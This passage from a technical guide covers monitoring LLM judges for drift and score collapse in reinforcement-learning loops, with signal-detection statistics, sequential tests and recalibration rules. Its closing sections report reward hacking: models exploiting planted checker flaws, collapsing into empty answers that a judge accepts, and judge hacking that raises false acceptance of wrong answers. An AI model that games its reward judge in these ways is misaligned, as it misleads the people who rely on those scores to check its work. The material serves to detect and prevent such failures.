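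In the simplest model, each answer makes an impression of some strength on the judge, and the judge accepts it if the impression exceeds a cutoff. Impressions from correct and from wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for correct answers further to the right. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them:

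$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})\right]$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The value of c is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct and 50% of wrong answers before training, and 60% and 20% afterwards:

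| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| False-positive rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Discrimination | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.28 | 1.09 | −0.19 |
| Criterion, c | −0.64 | +0.29 | +0.93 |

The judge has moved from clearly lenient to moderately strict, but its ability to tell the answers apart has barely changed. Discrimination is constant while d′ falls slightly, because only d′ depends on the assumed bell curves.

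*Judging the Judges* (2024) uses a model without bell curves, in which a judge recognizes the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P₊. The judge then accepts a correct answer with probability P_c + (1 − P_c)P₊ and a wrong one with probability (1 − P_c)P₊. The difference between these is P_c, so P_c equals discrimination. In the example, P_c stays at 0.40 while P₊ drops from 0.83 to 0.33. Both models support the conclusion that the judge's bias changed far more than its skill.

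A developer can't tell from one pair of acceptance rates whether the bell curves have equal width. Graded scores help, because each cutoff yields another pair. On a scale from 1 to 3, the developer can calculate the rates once counting only a 3 as acceptance and once counting a 2 or a 3. If d′ differs clearly between the cutoffs, the simple model doesn't fit. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half an acceptance and half a rejection to each group of answers before calculating the rates.

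Both judges must run at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because a difference in temperature could look like judge drift. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that temperature affected sensitivity and criterion together across 168,000 trials with three language models on factual questions.

The sign of c also depends on what a study counts as a detection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts rejecting a flawed answer as a hit, so a more negative c there means the judge rejects more readily. Sensitivity is the same under either convention.

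### The complete CoMAS system

The earlier table for complete CoMAS covered four points in training. Xue and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall at seven, and these figures also allow estimates of sensitivity and criterion. The false-positive rate follows if all three figures describe the same answers:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{a \times \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{precision})}{\text{precision} \times (1 - a)}$$

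The table gives the published recall and values calculated from the published figures:

| Step | Recall | Precision minus accuracy (points) | Discrimination | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.29% | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 33.36% | 4.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 38.11% | 4.3 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 37.65% | 4.4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 34.97% | 3.4 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
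| 25 | 33.20% | 4.7 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 28.95% | 4.4 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Sensitivity started near zero, rose a little in the first five steps and hardly rose after that. The criterion changed much more, becoming more lenient until step 10 and then stricter again.

A judge that accepts answers at random has a precision equal to the accuracy of the answers, so its precision rises whenever the answers improve. In Xue and colleagues' results, the judge's advantage over this baseline stayed near 4 points from step 5 onwards. Better answers therefore account for nearly all of the later rise in precision, although Xue and colleagues take the rising precision as evidence that the rewards became more accurate.

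Between steps 10 and 30, the calculated pass rate fell by about 8 points. In the three-part division, lower acceptance of correct answers reduced the rate by 4.0 points and lower acceptance of wrong answers reduced it by 4.3, while better accuracy raised it by 0.2.

The calculated columns assume that precision and recall were measured on the same answers as accuracy, but this may not be true. Xue and colleagues measured accuracy on a validation set and do not state whether precision and recall come from that set. The discrimination estimate of 0.05 at step 30 would fall to almost exactly zero if 50% of the scored answers were correct, instead of the reported 45.75%, and would rise to about 0.10 if 40% were correct.

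The fall in recall does not depend on this assumption. Recall kept falling at every measurement after step 10, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Xue and colleagues do not report how many answers each figure is based on. If only a score of 3 counts as acceptance, recall could fall because the judge gave correct answers a 2 more often, which is a milder change than calling them wrong.

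Even if the figures are accurate, they cover only two of the four cells in a cross-scoring table. Xue and colleagues also report that the agents' responses grew longer during training. The late judge may have applied the same standard as before to longer solutions, or to critiques that alleged more faults.

To separate these possibilities, a developer must extend cross-scoring to three components, because the CoMAS judge reads a critique along with each solution. Old and new versions of the solutions, critic and judge give eight combinations. The old critic must also critique the new solutions, and the new critic the old solutions. The developer can switch the three components from old to new in six orders and average each component's contribution over all six.

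With 500 solutions in each set, this test would take 4,000 verdicts and at most 2,000 critiques. That would add less than 1% to the roughly 768,000 outputs generated in the four-agent training run.

### Lessons from human marking

Testing organizations have the same problem when different people mark an exam in different years. Their standard check is trend scoring, in which the current markers rescore a sample of answers from earlier years. *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013) describes such a check on an English test, using random samples of earlier responses.

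Some designs choose papers for rescoring by their original score. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) distinguishes balanced samples, which have the same number of papers from each score category, from proportional samples, which follow the original score distribution. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) examines how this choice affects the statistics.

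Choosing answers by a language-model judge's earlier verdicts can make an unchanged judge seem to have changed. As an extreme example, suppose a judge ignores the answers and accepts 80% of them at random. A developer picks 100 answers it accepted and 100 it rejected, then has the same judge score them again. It accepts about 80% of each group, so the sample's pass rate rises from 50% to 80% and the judge seems far more lenient. Weighting the two groups by their original shares, 80% and 20%, corrects the pass rate to about 80% both times, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable. Choosing answers at random or by their correctness labels avoids the problem.

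Human marking also offers a way to compare many checkpoints when each has scored only some of the answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of summaries by people and by language models:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = k+1)}{P(\text{score} = k)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

Here θ is the quality of summary i, ρ the severity of rater r, δ the difficulty of scoring well on criterion d, and τ the difficulty of moving from score k to the next. In a reward loop, each judge checkpoint can count as a separate rater. If one checkpoint's severity is one unit higher than another's, its odds of giving the same answer the higher of two neighbouring scores are 37% of the other's. The checkpoints need not all score the same answers, as long as enough shared answers link them.

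This model infers quality from the ratings themselves, so an error that all checkpoints share becomes part of the estimated quality. It also gives each rater one level of severity for all answers, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic for human markers. That assumption would have failed for Gemma 4, which was harsher on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones. The model is useful for summarizing many checkpoints, but it doesn't replace correctness labels.

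### Choosing the probe set

Labelling takes little work when questions have answer keys. Zhou's key was strictly hidden, since it never appeared in a prompt or contributed to the reward, and it came from a separate set of solutions. A developer should still read a sample of the labels, because a program can mark a correct answer wrong for its format.

For open-ended tasks, people have to supply the labels. Li used existing human ratings of chatbot answers and summaries, and froze them before monitoring began. The ratings do not have to match the judge's scale exactly, because the comparison measures changes in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings, so a constant difference cancels out. If answers are rated on several criteria, each criterion needs its own comparison. For example, Li's stricter prompt lowered the scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity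 but slightly raised them for verbosity.

Errors in the labels make a judge look less discriminating than it is. If half of the answers are correct and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, measured discrimination is (1 − 2e) times the true value. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true discrimination of 0.50 is measured as 0.40. The old and new judges are measured against the same labels, so random errors shrink the difference between them but don't reverse it.

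The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. With 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, the standard error of discrimination is at most 0.05. That is enough to notice a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 but too imprecise for a judge like the one in CoMAS, whose discrimination was about 0.05. Measuring such a judge's discrimination to within 0.01 would take several thousand answers of each kind. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 well-chosen items can show what kind of change a working judge has undergone, but they recommend a larger check when the result is close to a threshold.

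A probe set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers lets a developer measure both acceptance rates well. If the probe answers resemble the training answers, the developer can then use the pass-rate identity to convert these rates to the model's accuracy in training.

A test set should include borderline answers because they react most to a change in strictness. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that when a strict rubric became lenient, each of four judges flipped its verdicts more often on ambiguous cases than on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. However, a set made up mainly of ambiguous cases would exaggerate drift. In Zhang and Yang's study, selection had a large effect on the result for Gemma, whose shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the selected proposals but only 0.11 in the wider pool. Any selected answers should therefore be accompanied by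 a random sample of the model's own answers, with separate results for each.

A probe set also becomes outdated as the model improves. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from two answers to a mathematics problem. Some judges were trained on answers from weaker models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and others on answers from stronger models, which solved about 45%. All nine combinations of base model and training method did worse on the stronger models' answers after training on the weaker models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

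Singh and colleagues' results also show that an old probe set can miss differences between judges. With one training method, Llama-3.1-8B did 7.0 points better at judging strong answers when it had trained on strong answers instead of weak ones. On weak answers, the difference was only 0.2 points, so a probe set of weak answers would have made the two judges look nearly identical. The study used separately trained judges, so the size of the effect may differ for a self-judge, but the reason to test on current answers is the same.

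Nearly all of these judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on questions they had, even though all the answers were new to them. A probe set built from training questions could therefore overstate how well a judge does on new ones.

A developer can keep the original probe answers throughout the run and periodically add a labelled batch from the current model. Replacing the whole set would break the comparison, because a change in the pass rate could then come from the new selection of answers. Both the saved starting judge and the current judge should score each new batch. Those scores fill the two missing cells of a new cross-scoring table, and the original answers still allow a direct comparison of all the judges.

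## Detecting drift while training runs

Results on the probe set vary slightly between checkpoints even when the judge's strictness hasn't changed, because the judge may score the same answer differently each time and the set is only a sample of possible answers. A developer who reacts to every small change will keep interrupting a healthy run, but waiting for certainty may mean training on bad rewards for many steps.

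### How many answers a check needs

Suppose the judge accepted 90% of correct answers at the start and accepts 80% now. If the two checks used separate samples of n correct answers, the standard error of the difference would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

With 200 correct answers at each check, the standard error is 0.035, so the fall is 2.8 standard errors. With 50, the fall is 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that the usual 5% test requires. Because the measured fall varies by chance, a test with 200 answers would detect a true fall of this size about 81% of the time, and a test with 50 about 29%. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.90 to 0.85, 80% of the time requires roughly 680 correct answers at each check. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, automates these calculations. Measuring the false-positive rate requires a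 separate sample of wrong answers.

Scoring the same answers each time makes a fall easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 200 correct answers, the current judge rejects 24 that the starting judge accepted and accepts 4 that it rejected. The true-positive rate has again fallen by 0.10, but the verdicts on the other 172 answers have not changed. With A and B for the two judges' verdicts on one answer, the variance of the difference is

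$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B) = 0.09 + 0.16 - 0.12 = 0.13$$

instead of 0.25. The standard error drops to 0.025 and the same fall is now 3.9 standard errors. With 50 answers and the same proportions, it would be 2.0. This calculation needs the verdict on every answer, so a developer should store more than the two rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the matching formulas for sets with several answers to one question.

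Having the judge score each probe answer several times and averaging the scores can help further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the effect of similar repetition when comparing two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. To reach the 5% significance level, their results must differ by 11 points if they aren't matched problem by problem, 8 points if they are, and 2 to 4 points if each model also answers every problem many times. Averaging reduces the randomness of the verdicts, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative probe set. A smooth curve over many checkpoints doesn't rule out that error either, because the same selection of answers affects every point.

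*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and two of its checks also suit a judge. The first is to repeat the run on the unchanged model, as in cross-scoring. The second is to report how large a change could have gone undetected. For example, if the true-positive rate fell by 0.01 with a standard error of 0.025, the 95% interval extends to a fall of about 0.06, so "no drift detected" would mean only that a fall much larger than 0.06 is unlikely.

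### The cost of looking repeatedly

A 5% test raises a false alarm once in 20 checks on average. Over 30 independent checks of an unchanged judge, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

Testing the true-positive and false-positive rates separately doubles the number of tests and raises the probability to about 95%. Checks on one probe set share the same answers and starting result, so they are not fully independent, and the true probability is lower but still far above 5%.

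A developer who knows the number of checks in advance can divide the 5% among them. With 30 checks, a change must reach about 3.1 standard errors to be significant. The fall of 0.10 is significant if the developer compares scores on the same 200 answers, but not if the samples are separate. Holm's correction, which *evalci* offers, is less strict, but it requires ranking the results of all the tests first, so it suits an analysis after the run.

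Another option is to act only when two checks in a row raise an alarm. If the errors are independent, this reduces the probability of a false alarm over 30 checks to about 7%, but it means waiting for one more check. The rule works less well if the starting result was unusually high by chance, because every later check then looks like a fall. Scoring the probe set several times at the start reduces this risk.

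### A test that allows any number of looks

Some tests limit the total probability of a false alarm no matter how often the developer checks the results. One kind works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, at odds that are fair if it has not.

Suppose the starting judge accepts 90% of the correct probe answers. The developer starts with a stake of 1, then repeatedly draws one of these correct answers at random and has the current judge score it. A rejection multiplies the stake by 1.9 and an acceptance multiplies it by 0.9. If the judge has not changed, the expected factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every verdict and raise an alarm once it reaches 20.

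If the acceptance rate has fallen to 80%, the stake grows by about 4.5% per verdict and reaches 20 after roughly 68 verdicts. Watching both rates for rises and falls requires four separate stakes, and each must reach 80 to keep the total false-alarm probability at 5%. In this example, reaching 80 takes about 100 verdicts.

Li uses this method to find out whether a drop in a product's scores comes from the product or from the judge. A cheap judge scores every output and a stronger one scores a random 30%. A first test raises an alarm if quality falls in any combination of topic and criterion. After every fifth output, the strong judge also rescores one of 200 fixed answers with human ratings. A second test watches the rescaled gap g between the judge's score and the human rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

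$$g = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human rating} + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{factor} = 1 \pm \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

Here g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. The plus sign tests for harsher scores and the minus sign for more lenient ones. Changes in the product cannot affect the fixed answers, so only a changed judge can trigger the second test, apart from false alarms.

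A changed judge can also trigger the first test, since harsher scores look like a worse product. Li therefore attributes the change to the judge if the second alarm comes before the first or within a set number of outputs after it (the guard window), and to the product otherwise.

### Detection, false alarms and cost

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Each setting had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs. After the first 300 outputs, the judge either received a stricter prompt or was replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model. The stricter prompt included instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. It lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.23, while the smaller model raised most of them by 0.02 to 0.07.

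The table compares the betting test with two older methods on the same rescored answers. The rolling z-test repeats an ordinary 5% test on the most recent results. The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations until they pass a limit, which Li set using extra streams without drift. Each cell gives the HelpSteer2 result first and the TL;DR result second. Delays are medians, measured in number of outputs.

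| Method | False alarms without drift | Lenient change detected | Delay | Harsh change detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 | 97% / 100% | 370 / 205 |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 | 73% / 83% | 138 / 72 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 | 65% / 100% | 530 / 248 |

The rolling z-test detects changes quickly, but it also raised an alarm in most streams where nothing had changed. It missed changes only in streams where it had already raised an alarm before the change. The betting test's delays are counted in outputs, but only every fifth output is rescored, so a delay of 370 outputs corresponds to 74 rescored answers.

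Identifying which component had changed was harder than detecting a change. In 120 HelpSteer2 streams with the harsher judge, half of which also had a worse product, the method wrongly flagged the product 29 times with a guard window of 50 outputs and 10 times with a window of 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt had a larger effect, these errors fell from 5 to 0. The smaller model never caused this error, but that was an easy test because the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

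With too few fixed answers, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. Li simulated a harsher judge in 60 HelpSteer2 streams by lowering its scores by 0.25, leaving the product unchanged. With 50 fixed answers, one rescored after every 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 streams.

The full method costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every output. Rescoring the fixed answers accounts for 0.20 of this, or about $0.37 per stream at Li's prices. A version costing 0.21 missed most declines in product quality. These figures exclude the cost of human ratings, which both datasets already contained. The simulation reuses stored scores, so an unchanged judge always repeats its verdicts exactly. A live judge's verdicts may vary between passes, which is another reason to average several passes when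 setting the baseline.

### A judge that changes at every update

With a self-judge, a test for any change will eventually raise an alarm over a trivial one. A developer should decide beforehand how much change is acceptable, as Li does for product quality with a margin of 0.05. If the true-positive rate started at 0.90, a test with that margin checks whether it has fallen below 0.85. Detecting a fall to 0.80 then takes about 330 verdicts instead of the 68 needed without a margin, which means waiting for two checkpoints at 200 verdicts per checkpoint.

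Drift can also reverse. In the complete CoMAS system, the share of correct answers accepted rose from 20% to 38% and then fell to 29%. A test against the starting value could have detected the early leniency, but not the later strictness. Detecting both requires a second test that starts from a later checkpoint. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 5%, each of the two stakes would have to reach 40 instead of 20 to raise an alarm.

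Li's attribution rule is of little use here because the same update changes both the answers and the judge, and the rule attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms fall within the guard window. Cross-scoring measures the effects of these two changes separately.

A fixed probe set also can't detect new kinds of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics in 12 pairings with frozen judges. In one pairing, the judge accepted 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% in steps 101 to 150. The share of test answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Rescoring old probe answers would not have revealed this, because the judge was frozen.

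Wang also found that the false-positive rate took an average of about 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing, to rise 30% of the way from its starting value to 1. A developer who labelled new answers only every 50 steps would usually have noticed too late. Wang tested accuracy every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that, which is a reasonable schedule for runs of this size.

### When to recalibrate

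Kleinkop and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when to revise a judge's prompt. They used streams of 500 rated chatbot turns in which the mix of cases changed after turn 214. One way was to revise the prompt on a fixed schedule, after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The other was to revise it whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 ratings reached 0.4 or 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

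Revising in response to errors matched or beat the fixed schedule in seven of eight comparisons. The most responsive setting, with 20 ratings and a limit of 0.4, had the lowest error with both revision methods tested. For one method, its average error was 0.49, against 0.59 on the fixed schedule. This setting also made the most revisions. The comparison covered one kind of shift and one judge model, and correct ratings arrived immediately, which rarely happens in practice.

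An early revision can also make a judge worse. In one setting, the first scheduled revision after the shift, made after turn 265, left the judge with about twice the error of the original, never-revised prompt. The error fell below the original's only after the next revision. The data behind the revision at turn 265 may explain this. Half of the turns it drew on (164 to 265) came from before the shift, as did all of the turns used to choose among candidate prompts (96 to 163). Kleinkop and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it is a reason to collect enough labelled cases after a change both to revise the prompt and to check the revision.

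*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitors a judge that checks short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts. The system raises an alert if the judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, so the threshold drops when people also find the texts hard to rate. A person must approve any revised criteria before they take effect. No alert occurred during a five-week trial, so the response to real drift has not been tested in live use.

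Revising the judge's prompt changes the reward, so the developer must measure a new baseline on the probe set before training continues.

### Choosing an action

Before acting on an alarm, the developer should score the probe set again with the same checkpoint to rule out a fault in the prompt or the parser. In the table, the pass rate is measured on current training answers, and the other two rates on the fixed probe answers. "Steady" means any change is within the chosen tolerance.

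| Pass rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Likely meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Steady | Steady | The answers have changed | Label new answers and check their accuracy and format |
| Falling | Steady | Falling | The judge rejects more wrong answers | Continue and record a new baseline |
| Falling | Falling | Falling equally | The judge is stricter on everything | Continue with more frequent checks |
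| Falling | Falling | Steady, or falling less | The judge rejects correct answers and discriminates less | Pause and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Rising | Steady | Steady, also on new answers | The answers have probably improved | Confirm with their measured accuracy and continue |
| Rising | Steady | Steady, but rising on new answers | The model writes errors that the judge accepts | Stop and improve the judge, since restoring an older version will not help |
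| Rising | Steady or rising | Rising more | The judge has become lenient | Pause and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Steady | Falling | Rising | The judge is losing discrimination while the pass rate hides it | Stop, even though the reward curve looks healthy |
| Near 0 or 1 | Near the same extreme | Near the same extreme | The scores have collapsed | Stop, because the scores can no longer rank answers |

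## Score collapse and what biased scores teach the model

A pass rate near 0 or 1 is the clearest sign of collapse, but a reward loop can have too few useful score differences well before the pass rate gets that extreme. Which differences are useful depends on which answers the training program compares, so a developer needs more than one measure.

### Measures of collapse

The simplest measure of score collapse is the share of scores at the bottom and at the top of the scale. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, logged 600 scores from a judge that scored from 0 to 1, and 573 were exactly 1.

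Entropy measures how evenly a judge uses its scale. If p_k is the share of scores with value k, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits when all scores are the same and 1.58 bits when a judge uses three possible scores equally often. If the other 27 scores in the example all had the same value, the entropy would be 0.26 bits.

Both measures pool the scores for all questions, but GRPO compares only answers to the same question. Suppose a judge gives 1 to every answer to half of the questions and 0 to every answer to the other half. The entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two values, but GRPO has nothing to learn from because the scores don't differ within any question.

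*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures ties within each group of answers. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are the same. The paper's example is a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The eight answers form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are tied, so the tie rate is 54%. The group is not uniform, so it still affects the model. The six tied answers each get an advantage of +0.47, the 0.6 gets −0.28 and the 0 gets −2.56. The update mainly pushes the model away from the worst answer and can't favour the best of the six tied answers.

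A judge that gave random decimals would almost never produce a tie, so a low tie rate doesn't show that the scores are informative. A high uniform-group rate can occur even with a perfect judge, which gives equal scores when the model always or never solves a question. On questions with answer keys, a developer can calculate this rate from the true labels too and compare the two.

### Why equal scores stop learning

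An equal shift in all of a group's scores cancels out, as with the earlier judge that became two points stricter. To see why, write each reward as r_i = c + s_i, where c is the same for every answer and s_i is the rest:

$$r_i - \mu_r = (c + s_i) - (c + \mu_s) = s_i - \mu_s$$

The standard deviation doesn't depend on c either. Every advantage is therefore 0 when the judge is the only source of reward and gives every answer the same score, whether that score is the lowest or the highest possible. If the loop also penalizes straying from the original model, only that penalty still changes the model, moving it back towards the original.

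Han and colleagues prove a similar result for a reward that multiplies the judge's score by another quantity. In their system, TraceLift, the model in training writes only the reasoning for a problem. A frozen model, the executor, turns the reasoning into a program or an answer, which a checker marks right or wrong. Half the reward is the checker's verdict, and the other half is the judge's score for the reasoning multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the executor's success rate.

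Let q_i be the executor's probability of success with reasoning i, and q₀ its probability without any reasoning. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same score c, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(q_i - q_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c)\,q_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for the whole group, and (1 + c)/2 is positive. The reward therefore ranks the reasoning exactly as q_i does, and the judge adds nothing to the ranking.

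The judge with 573 top scores was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with a rubric and used in a version of TraceLift trained on programming tasks. The resulting model solved 51.5% of 1,228 test items, compared with 52.3% for a model trained on the checker's verdict alone. The nine-item difference fits the prediction that a constant score adds nothing. A model trained with a scorer that had learned to tell good reasoning from versions with planted flaws solved 54.9%.

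### How fast yes/no verdicts become uniform

If a judge accepts each answer independently with probability p, all eight verdicts in a group are the same with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, and any given pair matches with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Pass rate | Entropy (bits) | Tie rate | Uniform groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50.0% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 68.0% | 16.8% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 90.5% | 66.3% |
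| 99% | 0.08 | 98.0% | 92.3% |

Pass rates of 20%, 5% and 1% give the same values as 80%, 95% and 99%. At a pass rate of 95% or 5%, two thirds of the groups produce no update, although the program still generates and judges all of their answers.

Real groups are uniform more often than this, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If a judge accepts 99% of answers to half of the questions and 61% of answers to the other half, the average pass rate is still 80%, but 47% of groups are uniform instead of 17%.

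The remaining groups can also train the model on the judge's errors. When a judge accepts seven answers and rejects one, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If the rejection was a random error, dividing by the standard deviation makes it one of the strongest signals in the batch.

An extreme pass rate also limits discrimination. If 40% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 95% of all answers, discrimination can't exceed 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08, even if every rejected answer is wrong. At a pass rate of 5%, it can't exceed 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13, even if every accepted answer is correct.

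### Tie rates and trained performance

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer scores lead to better training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on open-ended medical and scientific questions. A frozen judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, checked every answer against that question's rubric. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on four test sets.

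In one comparison, the judge scored each criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scale lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and lowered the uniform-group rate in seven. It led to better test results in 10 of 16 comparisons, but this is weak evidence of an improvement, because 16 coin tosses would give at least 10 heads 23% of the time.

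The benefit was clearer with the stronger judge, where the ten-point scale did better in seven of eight comparisons and raised the average score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.011. With the weaker judge, it did better in three of eight. The stronger judge's verdicts were less accurate on the ten-point scale, so the gain can't come from better accuracy and probably comes from the finer scores.

By contrast, checking all criteria in a single call, instead of one call per criterion, raised the uniform-group rate in all eight combinations and lowered the average test score by 0.008. But it also made the verdicts less accurate in seven of the eight, so ties may not have caused the lower score.

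A third comparison shows that ties are only part of the explanation. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best-trained model in 12 of 16 cases, with no consistent change in ties. They also accepted more answers than judges that wrote the critique first. Similarly, the CoMAS judge was harsh when it had a critique to read.

### Answers that become too similar

Score differences can also shrink because the answers become alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a loop in which a model writes several answers to each question and scores them itself. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer (chosen) to the lowest-scoring one (rejected). Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold.

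An outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the scores for this measurement in every round, so the shrinking gap reflects a change in the answers and is not evidence of judge drift. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so a smaller score gap does not weaken the update by itself. The similarity of the answers does. The update follows

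$$\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\bigr]$$

where y_w is the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, and the factor in front lies between 0 and 1. When the answers are nearly identical, the changes that would make each more likely are nearly identical too, and the difference in brackets approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove that it is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. The constant depends on the pair, so the proof guarantees a vanishing update only if the constant stays bounded as the answers converge.

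One method keeps a gap between chosen and rejected answers by taking rejected answers from the starting model when those score lower, and chosen answers from a more advanced version when those score higher. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model, the method reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary loop. Because it changes both the chosen and the rejected answers, the result doesn't show that the wider gap alone caused the gain.

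### Scores that vary but mislead

Scores that still vary can make the model better or worse. If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the training signal is roughly proportional to the judge's discrimination, D. Training then makes correct answers more likely when D is positive and less likely when D is negative. When D is zero, the model drifts at random.

A model can learn even when D is small, if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which left D at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When the rewards for half of the questions were reversed, D was zero and the model did not learn. But a positive D does not guarantee learning, as Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment with only 30% of the rewards reversed, when D was 0.4.

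The rule also fails if the judge's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose the earlier judge, which accepted 32 of 40 correct answers and 12 of 60 wrong ones, now accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, and two of the wrong answers contain it. The other 58 wrong answers still pass 20% of the time. Discrimination falls only from 0.60 to 0.57. But an answer with the phrase always earns 1, while a correct answer without it earns 0.8 on average, so the model gains most by using the phrase every time.

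Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment that planted flaws of this kind in a checker. When the checker rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the phrase then added too little reward for the model to keep repeating it. The harm depended on how much a phrase raised the reward and how often the model wrote it before training.

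Models also find flaws in the judge that nobody planted. In another experiment in the survey, five of ten runs against a yes/no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and became stuck within about 170 steps. They probably stayed stuck because once every answer is empty and accepted, all rewards are equal, so training no longer moves the model away from empty answers.

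### What strict judges taught two models

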